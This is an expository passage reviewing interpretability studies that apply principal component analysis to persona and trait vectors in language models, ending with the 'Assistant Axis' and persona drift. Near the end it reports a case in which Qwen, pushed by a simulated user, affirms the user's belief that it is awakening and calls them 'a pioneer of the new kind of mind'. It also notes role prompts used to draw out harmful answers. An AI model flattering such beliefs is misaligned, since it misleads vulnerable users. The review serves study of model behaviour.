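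Human rating studies avoid the problem because psychologists usually subtract each trait's average over people. Reversing a questionnaire's talkativeness scale then only changes the sign of each person's centred score for that trait. In the model studies, researchers subtract the average over traits, so reversing one trait changes what they subtract from every trait vector.

### How many components the traits need

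Lu and colleagues counted how many components it takes to explain 70 per cent of the variance in each model:

| Model | Trait vectors | Components for 70% | Role vectors | Components for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 239 | 4 | 448 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 240 | 4 | 463 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 240 | 7 | 377 | 19 |

These numbers are small, but comparing them with the thousands of dimensions in an activation exaggerates the result. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) makes this comparison when it calls Gemma's persona space, with its four role components, "remarkably low-dimensional". After centring, 448 vectors can span at most 447 dimensions, however large the space around them, just as three points always lie on a plane. The limit for 240 traits is 239.

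Four components is very few even against that lower limit, so the traits clearly overlap a great deal. If the 240 vectors were random and unrelated in a space of a few thousand dimensions, their variance would be spread almost evenly, and reaching 70 per cent would take well over a hundred components. *Where is the Mind?* generalises cautiously, noting that its evidence comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models.

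The 70 per cent threshold is a convention, and the picture looks less compact at a higher one. Geng and colleagues' first two components explain 37 and 22 per cent, but it takes 21 components to reach 90 per cent. A measure that needs no threshold is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along component $k$. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one component and 10 if ten components share it equally. The first worked example, with shares of 90 and 10 per cent, has a ratio of about 1.2, and the version with eight traits has one of about 1.8. Geng and colleagues report 5.16 for their 385 traits.

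The ratio depends on the model as well as on the list. Using the same 75 roles, Qin and colleagues found ratios of 3.4 for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for Qwen3-32B, 5.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and 8.6 for the 70B version. The roles spread over more dimensions in the larger model of each family, and over more in Llama than in Qwen. This fits with Lu and colleagues' figure of 19 role components for Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in their study. A longer list can't explain that figure, since Llama had the fewest role vectors of their three models.

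In both Qwen and Llama, the traits need fewer components than the roles. One likely reason is that a role affects what an answer is about. A chef talks about food and a leviathan about the sea, but a petty answer and a diplomatic answer can both be about a colleague who takes credit for someone else's work.

These percentages describe variation among the averaged vectors, not among individual replies. Lu and colleagues measured variation among replies separately, using 18,777 Assistant responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The role components accounted for 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

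They don't say how many components they included, which makes the result hard to judge. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, 400 perpendicular directions chosen at random would cover 8 per cent of the variance on average, and ten would cover 0.2 per cent. Covering a fifth to a third of the variance would be striking for ten components but more modest for 400. Either way, at least two thirds of the variation in ordinary chat lies outside the space of roles.

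### Right angles, rotation and factor analysis

PCA returns perpendicular components whatever the vectors are, because it restricts each new component to directions at right angles to the earlier ones. A second component perpendicular to "agreeable to antagonistic" is therefore not evidence either way about whether the model represents the two qualities as independent.

Principal component analysis can produce axes that match none of the qualities behind the data. For example, a model might represent warmth and conscientiousness as two directions 60 degrees apart, because people who write about warm characters often make them responsible too. If warm is at (2, 0), cold at (−2, 0), conscientious at (1, 1.73) and careless at (−1, −1.73), all four vectors have the same length. The first component then lies at 30 degrees, halfway between warmth and conscientiousness, and explains 75 per cent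 of the variance. Its poles are "warm and conscientious" and "cold and careless". The second component is perpendicular to the first and separates conscientious but cold people from warm but careless ones.

Llama's first trait component has both "supportive" and "conscientious" near one end. The model might have one broad quality of being well behaved, or it might have two distinct qualities that PCA has blended because they point in similar directions. We can't tell which from the component alone.

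Psychologists deal with blends by rotating the axes. After deciding how many dimensions to keep, they turn the axes within that space until each trait lies close to one axis and far from the others, which usually makes the axes easier to name. Varimax, a popular method, keeps the axes perpendicular. Oblique rotations allow other angles, so in the example above an oblique rotation could recover warmth and conscientiousness at their true angle of 60 degrees.

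Rotation leaves the space and the total variance explained unchanged, but it changes where the axes point, how much variance each one explains, and therefore what people call them. The five human dimensions usually come from rotated solutions, while Lu and colleagues and Geng and colleagues interpret unrotated components. A mismatch between a component and a human factor could come from this difference in method rather than from any difference between models and people. Work on trait adapters, discussed below in the comparison with the Big Five, does use rotated factors.

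Factor analysis also differs from PCA in what it tries to explain. It models each measurement as

$$x = \Lambda f + \varepsilon$$

where $f$ stands for a few common factors, $\Lambda$ contains the weights that connect them to the measurements, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is peculiar to each measurement, including error. The factors have to account only for what the traits share. PCA has no $\varepsilon$, so it counts everything as variance to explain. If the vector for "ritualistic" contains a lot of vocabulary about candles and incense that no other trait involves, factor analysis can set this aside, while PCA includes it in the total. With hundreds of strongly overlapping traits, the two methods often give similar leading dimensions, and rotation tends to make more difference than the choice between them.

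A factor model can also be wrong, because it implies a particular pattern of correlations. A researcher can measure how far the data depart from that pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) does this for language models' scores on capability benchmarks, using several standard fit indices to choose between competing factor models. PCA, by contrast, can reproduce any matrix exactly if one keeps all the components, so its close fit to the data is not evidence for a theory.

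*semanticfa* (2026), a software package for analysing questionnaires, applies factor analysis to vectors. It uses a language model to turn the text of each question into a vector, then treats the similarities between the vectors as though they were correlations between people's answers. These vectors represent the wording of questions rather than a model acting out a trait, but the same calculation would work on trait vectors.

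### Checks on stability

PCA returns components for any data, including pure noise. Three kinds of check help to show which components deserve a name.

The simplest is a shuffled baseline, known as parallel analysis. The psychologist John Horn proposed it in 1965, and *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) describes a popular later version. The researcher shuffles the numbers within each column of the matrix, which keeps each column's values but removes the relationships between columns. Repeating this many times shows how large the singular values get by chance. The researcher then keeps only the components whose singular values exceed, say, the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. Other versions generate random data instead of shuffling. *Beyond Unidimensionality* (2026), a study of performance ratings, uses 500 random data sets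 of the same size as the real one.

According to *Nonparametric Identification*, existing versions of parallel analysis are sensitive to large signals. A dominant first component raises the shuffled baseline, which can hide smaller components that are real. This could matter for personality axes because trait vectors have a dominant first component.

The test may also be too easy to pass, because differences between any two sets of fluent answers probably lie more along some directions in activation space than others, whether or not they concern character. A stricter baseline would use vectors from a couple of hundred pairs of instructions unrelated to personality, such as writing about ships or about trains. If those vectors also needed only four components to explain 70 per cent of their variance, the low dimensionality would be a general property of the model's activations.

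A second check is to split the data in half. One could calculate all 240 trait vectors twice, once from 120 of the questions and once from the other 120, then run PCA on each set and compare the components. This would show whether the axes depend on the particular questions and answers used.

Neither of these checks tests how much the components depend on the choice of traits. Testing that requires resampling the traits, which means repeatedly drawing a random selection from the list, recalculating the components and measuring how much they move. Components with similar variances, such as the two tied at 36 above, are especially likely to swap places or blend. Resampling cannot reveal a dimension that the list leaves out, because it only draws from traits already on the list.

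Lu and colleagues don't appear to report any of these three checks for their trait components, but they did compare the components across models. For every pair of models, the traits' positions on the first component correlated above 0.81, and those on the second and third correlated at least 0.70. The first role component correlated even more strongly across models, at over 0.92, but the third role component in Gemma was almost unrelated to the third in the other two models.

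The first component is unlikely to be noise, because models from three developers agree on it. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the component doesn't depend on the particular list, prompts and questions used, because all three models received the same ones. The lower role components are evidently less reliable than the first, so names for them, such as "passionate to robotic" for Llama's third role component, should be given less weight.

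Lu and colleagues also ran text written by the chat version of Gemma through the base version, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. The base version's first three role components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version. Here too, part of the agreement comes from the shared text. The first component can also differ between closely related models. In Llama 3.1 70B, unlike Llama 3.3 70B, it did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest.

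*Extracting Persona Subspaces* tested whether the ordering of personas on each component was stable across layers. In two small models, the average rank correlations between layers were 0.85, 0.70 and 0.70 for the first three components. The residual stream is a running sum, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information and some agreement between them is expected.

Geng and colleagues split their human raters into random halves and found almost identical relationships between traits, with a correlation of 0.998. For the model, they calculated each trait vector separately from different pairs of fictional characters. Vectors for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.60, compared with almost zero for vectors of different traits. This is close to a split-half test, but of individual trait vectors rather than components. They also shuffled the trait labels to test the match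 between model and humans, but this doesn't test whether the components are stable.

Qin and colleagues did more to test their axis. When they built it without some of the roles and then placed those roles along it, the order still matched the five social scales well, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in both of the small models. They also ran tests with shuffled scale labels. Their small-to-large direction matched the first component better than chance, but when they rebuilt the direction from each shuffled set for comparison, the original ordering of the roles was not significantly better than chance. With only 75 points in thousands of dimensions, the difference between almost any two groups gives a direction that separates them, so a correct ordering of the roles used to build an axis is weak evidence. The ordering along the first component is more informative because PCA doesn't use the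 labels.

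## What the named poles mean

A label such as "analytical to intuitive" is one reader's summary of the words nearest each end of a component, and another reader could summarise them differently.

### How a component gets its name

To name a component, Lu and colleagues first computed its cosine similarity to every trait vector. For a component $w$ and a trait vector $v$, this is the trait's score divided by the length of its vector:

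$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The researchers then ranked the traits, read the words at both ends of the ranking, and chose a pair of words to describe them. They did this by hand, with some help from a language model, and call their interpretations mainly qualitative.

Dividing by the length affects which words reach the top of the list. In the worked example in the last section, "diplomatic" was at (3, 1), so it scores 3 on the horizontal component and has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to it. Suppose "tidy" were at (0.3, 0) because the model barely changed its answers when told to be tidy. It would score only 0.3, but its cosine similarity would be 1, so it would top the list. A component can therefore be named after words with short vectors, even though long vectors have the most influence on its direction.

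Each trait vector contrasts a trait with its opposite, so if "artistic" is near one pole, "not artistic" is near the other, apart from any shift due to centring. A component may therefore describe a single quality, present at one end and missing at the other, even when its label contains two positive-sounding words.

### Three trait components in three models

The table shows the five traits that Lu and colleagues found nearest each end of the first three components, along with their labels.

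| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | Regulated to reactive | Regulated to reactive | Agreeable to antagonistic |
| One end | methodical, calm, conscientious, moderate, structuralist | calm, solemn, serious, methodical, conscientious | diplomatic, supportive, conscientious, strategic, earnest |
| Other end | edgy, whimsical, mercurial, zealous, goofy | mercurial, edgy, temperamental, irreverent, manic | flippant, impulsive, visceral, petty, bitter |
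| Second component | Understated to expansive | Analytical to intuitive | Analytical to intuitive |
| One end | literal, efficient, concise, closure-seeking, understated | literal, materialist, avoidant, grounded, understated | reserved, dispassionate, detached, rationalist, grounded |
| Other end | charismatic, curious, generous, exploratory, proactive | rhetorical, eloquent, philosophical, metaphorical, artistic | rhetorical, dramatic, metaphorical, poetic, artistic |
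| Third component | Flexible to imposing | Accessible to erudite | Accessible to erudite |
| One end | improvisational, accommodating, empathetic, gregarious, casual | benevolent, forgiving, accommodating, empathetic, gregarious | casual, chill, accessible, empathetic, forgiving |
| Other end | dominant, arrogant, esoteric, perfectionist, bombastic | esoteric, cynical, callous, specialized, erudite | technical, bombastic, specialized, ritualistic, erudite |

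Components from two models get the same label if the traits' positions on them correlate at 0.85 or more. Gemma and Qwen reach this cutoff on the first component (0.93), and Qwen and Llama reach it on the second (0.86) and third (0.91). The other pairs fall below it, with correlations above 0.81 on the first component and above 0.70 on the other two.

Lu and colleagues don't explain why they chose a cutoff of 0.85. At 0.80, all three models would have had the same label for the first component. At 0.90, Qwen and Llama would have had different labels for the second.

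#### Regulated to reactive, or agreeable to antagonistic

Lu and colleagues also roughly name the first component "conscientious to impulsive" for all three models. "Serious to unserious" would fit Gemma's and Qwen's lists too, since whimsical and goofy people aren't especially reactive.

The correlations over all the traits show that Llama's component is similar to the other two models', but its ten words share only "conscientious" with each of their lists. The lists probably exaggerate the difference because many traits lie almost equally close to a pole, so a slight tilt of the component changes which five come first.

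The regulated pole combines an even temper with careful work, two qualities that don't always go together in people. *PERSONA* found the same combination in individual trait vectors. The vector for "calm" had a cosine similarity of 0.751 to "dependable" and −0.714 to "careless", although the paper had not paired calm and careless as opposites. "Outgoing" and "careless" had a similarity of 0.635. *PERSONA* attributes these figures to cultural stereotypes in the training text. Inaccurate role-play could also produce them, if the model writes in a rushed and agitated way when told to be careless.

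#### Analytical to intuitive, or understated to expansive

The label "analytical to intuitive" fits the second component poorly. Neither word appears among the ten traits for Qwen or for Llama. "Rationalist" is close in meaning to "analytical", but "avoidant" is not, and Qwen's "philosophical" lies at the intuitive end, though many philosophers would consider it closer to analytical.

The traits at the intuitive end all relate to elaborate language. Both models have "rhetorical", "metaphorical" and "artistic" there, while Qwen also has "eloquent" and Llama has "poetic". "Plain to ornate" would describe both lists better. Lu and colleagues partly acknowledge this by adding that Llama's component also seems to run from reserved to dramatic.

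Gemma's version runs from literal, efficient and concise to charismatic, curious and exploratory. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a contrast between efficiency and exploratory energy. It may simply reflect answer length, since a model told to be concise will write less than one told to be exploratory. Correlating each trait's position on the component with the average length of its answers would help check this. Lu and colleagues already have the answers but don't appear to report this correlation.

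#### Accessible to erudite, or flexible to imposing

"Accessible to erudite" is the best-supported label, at least for Llama, where both words are among the traits nearest the poles. A casual, accessible answer presumably differs from a technical, specialised one mainly in how hard it is to follow.

Qwen's component also seems to include kindness, with "benevolent" and "forgiving" at one end and "cynical" and "callous" at the other. Lu and colleagues note that its erudite end feels colder than Llama's. They named Gemma's component "flexible to imposing", though they think "accessible to erudite" would also fit. It runs from accommodating and empathetic to dominant and arrogant.

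A psychologist who saw only Gemma's list might well call the axis agreeableness. Lu and colleagues used "agreeable" for Llama's first component instead. Most people would consider "empathetic" an agreeable trait. It is among the five traits nearest the accessible or flexible end of the third component in all three models, but it isn't among the five nearest either end of the first component in any of them.

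### The second and third role components

For roles, the first component separates Assistant-like characters from theatrical ones, a contrast discussed in the next section. Lu and colleagues found the later role components harder to describe.

The second component is labelled "collective to individual" in Qwen and Llama, and the two models' versions of it correlate at 0.89. The collective end includes swarm, hive and egregore, an occult term for a spirit that a group creates by thinking together. The other end includes teenager, amateur and procrastinator in both models, as well as fool and comedian in Llama. What these roles have in common is closer to inexperience or lack of discipline than to individuality, since a hermit is at least as individual as a teenager.

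Gemma's second role component has a correlation below 0.61 with each of the others. It is labeled "informal to systematic" and runs from chef, bartender and podcaster to theorist, synthesizer and summarizer.

The labels for the third component all have question marks in the paper. Gemma's label is "solitary to relational?", with archaeologist, collector and composer at one end and teacher, tutor and assistant at the other.

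Qwen's axis is labeled "empathetic to blunt?", with caregiver, counselor and healer at the empathetic end and hacker, spy, saboteur, smuggler and robot at the blunt end. "Blunt" doesn't fit spies and smugglers well, because their work depends on concealment. "Caring to covert" would suit most of these roles better, though not the robot.

Llama's third role component is labeled "passionate to robotic?". It runs from idealist, evangelist and altruist to robot, mathematician, virus and void. The roles at the two ends could differ in how much they feel or in whether they have a cause to promote. Lu and colleagues say that Qwen's and Llama's third role components both roughly span intuitive to analytical roles, but the two components correlate at only 0.56.

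### "Emotional" versus "analytical"

No study appears to have labeled a principal component exactly "emotional versus analytical". The nearest wording is in *Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (2025), which places three personas on a "Logic–Emotion" axis. The paper defines this axis before placing the personas on it, so its results can't show that personas naturally differ most along such an axis.

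Lu and colleagues use "analytical" and "intuitive" to describe both the second trait component and the third role component of Qwen and Llama, but the words seem to mean different things in the two cases. The intuitive end of the trait component is full of rhetoric and metaphor, while the intuitive end of the role component has counselors and idealists, who can speak plainly. Both components are directions in the same activation space, so their cosine similarity would show how closely they align, but Lu and colleagues don't appear to report it.

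"Emotional" has several meanings, which fall on different trait components. It can mean volatile, like the mercurial and temperamental characters at the reactive end of Qwen's first component. It can also mean expressive, which fits the dramatic end of Llama's second component, or sympathetic, which fits the empathetic end of the third. "Analytical" is also split across components, with methodical traits on the first, rationalist traits on the second and technical traits on the third.

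A researcher who wanted an emotional-to-analytical axis could build one directly, by prompting for emotional and analytical answers and subtracting the averages. If $u$ is the resulting vector, scaled to length 1, then

$$\cos^2(u, w_1) + \cos^2(u, w_2) + \cos^2(u, w_3) \leq 1$$

Each term is the share of $u$'s squared length that lies along one component. If the three cosines were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the shares would be 25, 36 and 16 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would lie outside all three components. It would be wrong to name any single component after an axis spread across them like this.

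#### Feeling, expression or figures of speech

The second trait component is still the best candidate. At its dramatic and poetic end, the model might be writing as someone who feels a lot, shows their feelings, or likes metaphors.

Llama's list gives some support to all three interpretations. "Dispassionate" and "detached" concern feeling, "reserved" concerns showing it, and "metaphorical" concerns language. Qwen's list has hardly any words about feeling. One end includes "literal", "materialist" and "grounded", and the other includes "eloquent", "philosophical" and "metaphorical". Since the two components correlate at 0.86, a good interpretation should fit both, and figurative language fits them best. On that interpretation, "analytical" may mean little more than "unornamented".

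Axes calculated from emotions look quite different. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applied PCA to vectors for 171 emotions in a Gemma model. The first component explained 26.7 per cent of the variance and ran from optimistic, kind and cheerful to terrified, hysterical and frightened. The second explained 13.4 per cent and ran from playful, outraged and indignant to nostalgic, serene and depressed. The first axis corresponds to pleasantness and the second to arousal. Neither has an unemotional end, because both ends of each axis are emotions.

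The emotion vectors would help test what the dramatic end of the trait component means. If it means strong feeling, terror, joy and grief should all lie closer to that end than neutral text does. If it means outward expression, outrage should lie closer to it than quiet sadness. If it means figurative language, position along the component should depend more on the choice of words than on the emotion.

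Single sentences can also distinguish the possibilities. "My father died in March and I still set a place for him at dinner" is full of feeling but contains no figure of speech. "A mortgage is an anchor with a kitchen" is a metaphor with little feeling. "What a magnificent spreadsheet!" is expressive and almost literal. A researcher could have the model write a few hundred sentences of each type, matched for length, and project their activations onto the component.

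### The 2024 precursor

In 2024, Allbert and colleagues published trait lists for five components but did not name the components. They compiled their 179 traits from established models of personality and from common adjectives. For each trait, they wrote a system prompt and ran Llama 3 8B on 1,500 questions and instructions from the Alpaca dataset, a public collection for training chat models. The table gives four of the traits they list near each end of each component.

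| Component | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | neglectful, uninterested, negligent, apathetic | strategic thinker, visionary pragmatist, planner, diplomatic negotiator |
| 2 | amiable, outgoing, sociable, extroverted | unsympathetic, rigid thinker, loner, aloof |
| 3 | passive, timid, shy, reserved | vengeful, competitive, bold, fanatical |
| 4 | fragile, sensitive, emotional, introverted | spontaneous, unsystematic, practical thinker, disorganized |
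| 5 | violent, torturous, murderous, sadistic | arrogant, conventional, perfectionist, showy |

The first three axes are fairly easy to name and could be called "negligent to strategic", "sociable to aloof" and "timid to aggressive". The fourth is much harder, because no obvious word describes people who are both practical and disorganized. One end of the fifth is plainly about violence, but arrogance or conventionality would be a strange opposite for it.

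This may be partly because Allbert and colleagues used neutral prompts instead of prompts for the opposite traits, so nothing in their method ensures that a trait's opposite lies at the other end. The fifth component may mostly separate text about crimes from other text.

The reported cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity) show how closely each trait lines up with its component. The nearest trait to the first component, "neglectful", has a distance of 0.271, or a similarity of about 0.73. The nearest to the fourth, "fragile", has a distance of 0.535. That is a similarity of 0.465, or an angle of about 62 degrees, so even the closest trait word describes the fourth component badly.

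The list of traits included both "emotional" and "analytical", but they are not at opposite ends of any of the five components. "Emotional" is towards the fragile end of the fourth component, with a similarity of about 0.45. "Analytical" is near the aloof end of the second, at about −0.52, opposite words like "sociable" and "fun-loving", so the model seems to have played analytical people as unsociable.

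The fourth component shows a hint of the expected contrast, with "practical thinker" at the opposite end from "emotional". When Allbert and colleagues sorted the traits into 20 clusters of similar vectors, "practical thinker" fell into the same cluster as "analytical", "logical" and "scientific", while "emotional" fell into one with "intuitive", "sensitive" and "neurotic". However, "unsystematic", which is not an analytical trait, is at the same end of the fourth component as "practical thinker".

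### How far to trust a label

The same component can have several reasonable names, as Llama's first trait component shows, but some names are poor descriptions. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* interprets its axis between Chinese and Indian culture as the "degree of identity adherence". A useful label has to describe how the two ends differ, but a model playing a Chinese character and a model playing an Indian one may both adhere closely to their identities.

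The name given to a pole can depend heavily on which few roles are listed first. In Gemma, the second role components of the base and chat versions are closely similar, but the roles nearest one end are chef, bartender, playwright, amateur and podcaster in one version and amateur, chameleon, presenter, tutor and teacher in the other. The label "informal" suits the bartender in the first list better than the teacher in the second.

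On the third component, one version has archaeologist, collector, composer, philosopher and naturalist at one end, and "solitary" is a sensible name for that group. The other version has philosopher, simulacrum, virus, purist and avatar at the corresponding end, and "solitary" does not fit a virus. Lu and colleagues seem to have swapped the two versions in one of their tables, but the comparison holds either way.

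A label based on the ten words at the ends of a component reflects only about 4 per cent of the 240 traits. The rest also contribute to the component, and the label may not fit them. For instance, the five traits nearest one pole might all be poetic, while most of the others on that side are merely friendly. Calling the pole "ornate" would then mislead people about most of the traits on that side. A trait in the middle is also ambiguous, since it may be unrelated to the component or may combine features of both ends.

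The vocabulary researchers start with can influence the names they choose. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) read the ten adjectives at each end of five components and assigned each component to one of the Big Five. The paper acknowledges that the correspondence is imperfect, then claims that it is one-to-one. Researchers who already have five names for five components may be tempted to name every component, even if one or two of the names fit badly.

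*Persona Cartography*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to find traits without choosing them in advance. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a 72-item questionnaire after each of 2,500 simulated conversations and ran a factor analysis on the answers. They named the four factors Tone, Initiative, Didacticism and Epistemic Caution. These sound like qualities of a chatbot, unlike "bitter" and "petty", which sound like qualities of a person. The data also differed, so the difference in names can't be attributed to vocabulary alone.

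A numerical check of a label does not help if it uses the same data as the label. *Under Pressure* (2026) applied PCA to seven vectors for emotional framings of a prompt, such as threat, shame and encouragement. To test whether the first component separated positive framings from negative ones, the researchers took the difference between the average of two positive vectors and the average of three negative ones. Its cosine similarity to the component was 0.951. A high similarity was likely from the start, because those five vectors were among the seven that produced the component, and the component explained 59.5 per cent of the variance. The paper limits the claim to its small set of conditions.

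### A blind naming test

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, came close to testing labels blind, though for writing style rather than personality. They had a model answer the same prompt 30 times with some randomness, averaged the activations over each answer and applied PCA to the 30 results. They then steered the model in both directions along each of the first two components. For each component, they gave a small Llama model the two resulting texts, without identifying the model that wrote them, and had it name the difference in one word.

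They repeated this for 20 prompts and tested the labels with people in two ways. First, eight annotators listed the style controls they wanted for each prompt, without seeing the labels. For the best model, Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8 per cent of the labels matched an annotator's request. Two phrases counted as a match if their numerical representations had a similarity of at least 0.65. That threshold is loose enough to match "sarcasm" with "cynicism", although a sarcastic person need not be cynical.

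Annotators then saw each label with the two texts and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Of these ratings, 75.6 per cent were 4 or 5. Mallavarapu and Gu report that 57.5 per cent of ratings agreed exactly and 90.9 per cent agreed to within one point. The second figure partly reflects the high ratings, since when most ratings are 4 or 5, they will usually be within a point of each other.

When Mallavarapu and Gu applied PCA to representations of the finished text instead of the model's activations, only 38.4 per cent of the labels matched a request, and the components mostly reflected length and shared vocabulary. When they used activations from DeepSeek-7B-Chat, only 35.3 per cent matched, apparently because that model's main components reflected formatting.

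The annotators rated whether each label was accurate but didn't compare labels, so "formal" and "polite" might both score a 4 for the same pair of texts. A stricter test would be to use a label to predict where new traits fall, but nobody appears to have done this for personality components.

A researcher could first set aside 60 of the 240 traits at random and calculate the components from the other 180. One group of people would see all 180 traits ranked along a component and write a name and a one-sentence definition for each end. They would not know the model or the component's number. Some rankings would come from random directions in the space of the trait vectors, to show how readily people find names for arbitrary axes.

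A second group would see only the names and definitions, and would place the 60 remaining traits between the two poles. The researcher would compare their order with the traits' actual order along the component using Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of traits and $d_i$ is the difference between trait $i$'s two ranks. Take five traits whose true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If people given the label "plain to ornate" ranked them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences would add up to 2 and $\rho$ would be 0.9. If people given "analytical to emotional" ranked them 3, 1, 2, 5, 4, the sum would be 8 and $\rho$ would be 0.6. "Plain to ornate" would be the better name, although in practice five traits would be far too few to decide it.

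The label should also predict more accurately than a simple ordering from pleasant to unpleasant, which might predict the first component quite well. A perfect score is unrealistic, since people disagree about how traits show up in text. Geng and colleagues showed annotators 100 responses without revealing which pole of a trait the model had been told to express, and pairs of annotators agreed on 76 per cent of the responses.

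The most useful traits to hold out are those whose expected positions depend on which rival label is right, and they need not come from the original list. A researcher could compute new vectors for "melancholic" and "flowery", since a melancholic answer can express strong feeling in plain words, while a flowery answer can express little feeling. If "flowery" landed near the poetic end of Llama's second component and "melancholic" near the middle, that would be good evidence that the component concerns language more than feeling.

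## Why the first axis separates Assistant-like personas from the rest

The first principal component of Lu and colleagues' role vectors has bards, ghosts and hermits at one end and reviewers, consultants and analysts at the other. The order of the roles along this component is nearly the same in all three models.

Lu and colleagues recorded the default Assistant's activations separately and projected them onto the components. With each component scaled to a length of 1, the Assistant lies only 0.03 from the professional end of the first component, which makes it an extreme case there. It is fairly ordinary on the other components, where it lies between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end (0.50 is the exact middle).

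### The Assistant Axis

The Assistant Axis is a difference of means. Lu and colleagues took the average activation for the default Assistant and subtracted the average role vector:

$$a = h_A - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Here $h_A$ is the Assistant's average activation and $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the role vectors. PCA on the roles also starts by subtracting an average role vector. If both role averages cover the same roles, the Assistant Axis runs from the centre of the role vectors to $h_A$.

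At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this arrow and the first component is above 0.71 in all three models. That is high for a space with thousands of dimensions, where two unrelated vectors are usually almost perpendicular. But at a similarity of 0.71, the arrow and the component are still 45 degrees apart, and only about half of the arrow's squared length (0.71²) lies along the component. The other half may include whatever separates the default Assistant from all the roles, even the consultant.

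Lu and colleagues recommend using the difference of means instead of the first component because PCA may not find the same contrast in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, the default Assistant was not at either end of the first component. The difference of means avoids this problem because it points towards the Assistant by construction.

The interesting result is that the direction from the average role to the Assistant lies fairly close to the first principal component, the direction along which the roles differ most. The existence of an Assistant Axis is not a discovery in itself, because one could construct such an axis for any role. For example, subtracting the average role from the ghost would give a "Ghost Axis" with the ghost at one end.

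### Steering towards and away from the Assistant

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as economist, accountant and debugger. They wrote four system prompts for each role and combined them with five questions about identity, including "What is your name?" and "Are you a large language model?" A judge model classified each answer as coming from the Assistant or from a human, nonhuman or mystical character.

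Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to adopt the role given in the prompt. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Qwen usually described itself as human, Gemma more often as a nonhuman character, and Llama as either about equally often. Steering along the first role component had similar effects. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt used a role to ask for them.

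With very strong steering, the models wrote mystical prose whatever their role. Gemma, playing a judge, called itself "the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Llama, playing a planner, described itself pausing to gaze into the whispers of the cosmos, then gave its name as Ka'zion.

Planning doesn't require a mystical style, so the style probably comes from the axis. The axis points away from the average of a list of roles that includes prophets, bards, wraiths and a leviathan. An axis built from plumbers, nurses and shopkeepers might have made the planner sound like a plain-spoken tradesman instead. Recomputing the axis without the fantastical roles would show how much of the mysticism comes from them.

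### Emotional and self-reflective conversations

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to track the Assistant through longer conversations. Other language models played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The models being tested had no system prompt. After each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over the responses and projected the result onto the axis.

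The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code. They moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems and about whether AI has experiences, whichever of the three models played the user. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, and Llama drifted most in the discussions of AI.

In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was waking up. Qwen hedged at first, but its projection onto the first axis fell as the user kept pushing. By the time the user mentioned worried relatives, Qwen was calling the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

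The model's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numerical representations of their meaning and used these to predict the position of the next response. The messages accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in that position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how much it changed from the previous response. A conversation can still deteriorate gradually, since each side responds to the other and the user's messages may become more extreme.

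The messages that lowered the projection included emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular voice, such as one to make a text "rougher, more ironic". A request like that is an ordinary editing job, so a low projection can reflect a change in prose style even if the model is still acting as a helpful assistant.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account of what may be changing. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They compared Gemma 3 4B, a small model, when it replied as the default Assistant, when it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog, and when it wrote a story.

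One feature was active in only 4.3 per cent of the Assistant's replies, but in every story and in at least 97.5 per cent of the replies from the janitor, the robot and the dog. It was active in 45 per cent of the replies from the English teacher, the character most like the Assistant in style. Strengthening the feature added literary flourishes and depth of character. Suppressing it made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a character, often with an introductory remark. Danilov and colleagues describe this feature and a related one as parts of an "Immersive Simulation Mode".

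The default Assistant sometimes entered this mode without any request for role-play. The feature was active in 23 per cent of replies to stressed users and 16.2 per cent of replies to angry users, and some of those replies contained stage directions. Gemma entered the mode at once, while Llama 3.1 8B took several turns. Danilov and colleagues connect this with drift along the Assistant Axis. They built a similar axis for Gemma 3 4B and found that steering with the feature moved activations along it in the expected direction, but they did not test Lu and colleagues' models.

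The first role component may measure immersion, meaning how much the model writes from inside a character instead of describing one from outside. Immersion would explain why steering away from the Assistant produces both invented biographies and purple prose. It would also explain why emotional conversations and requests for an ironic voice have similar effects on the projection.

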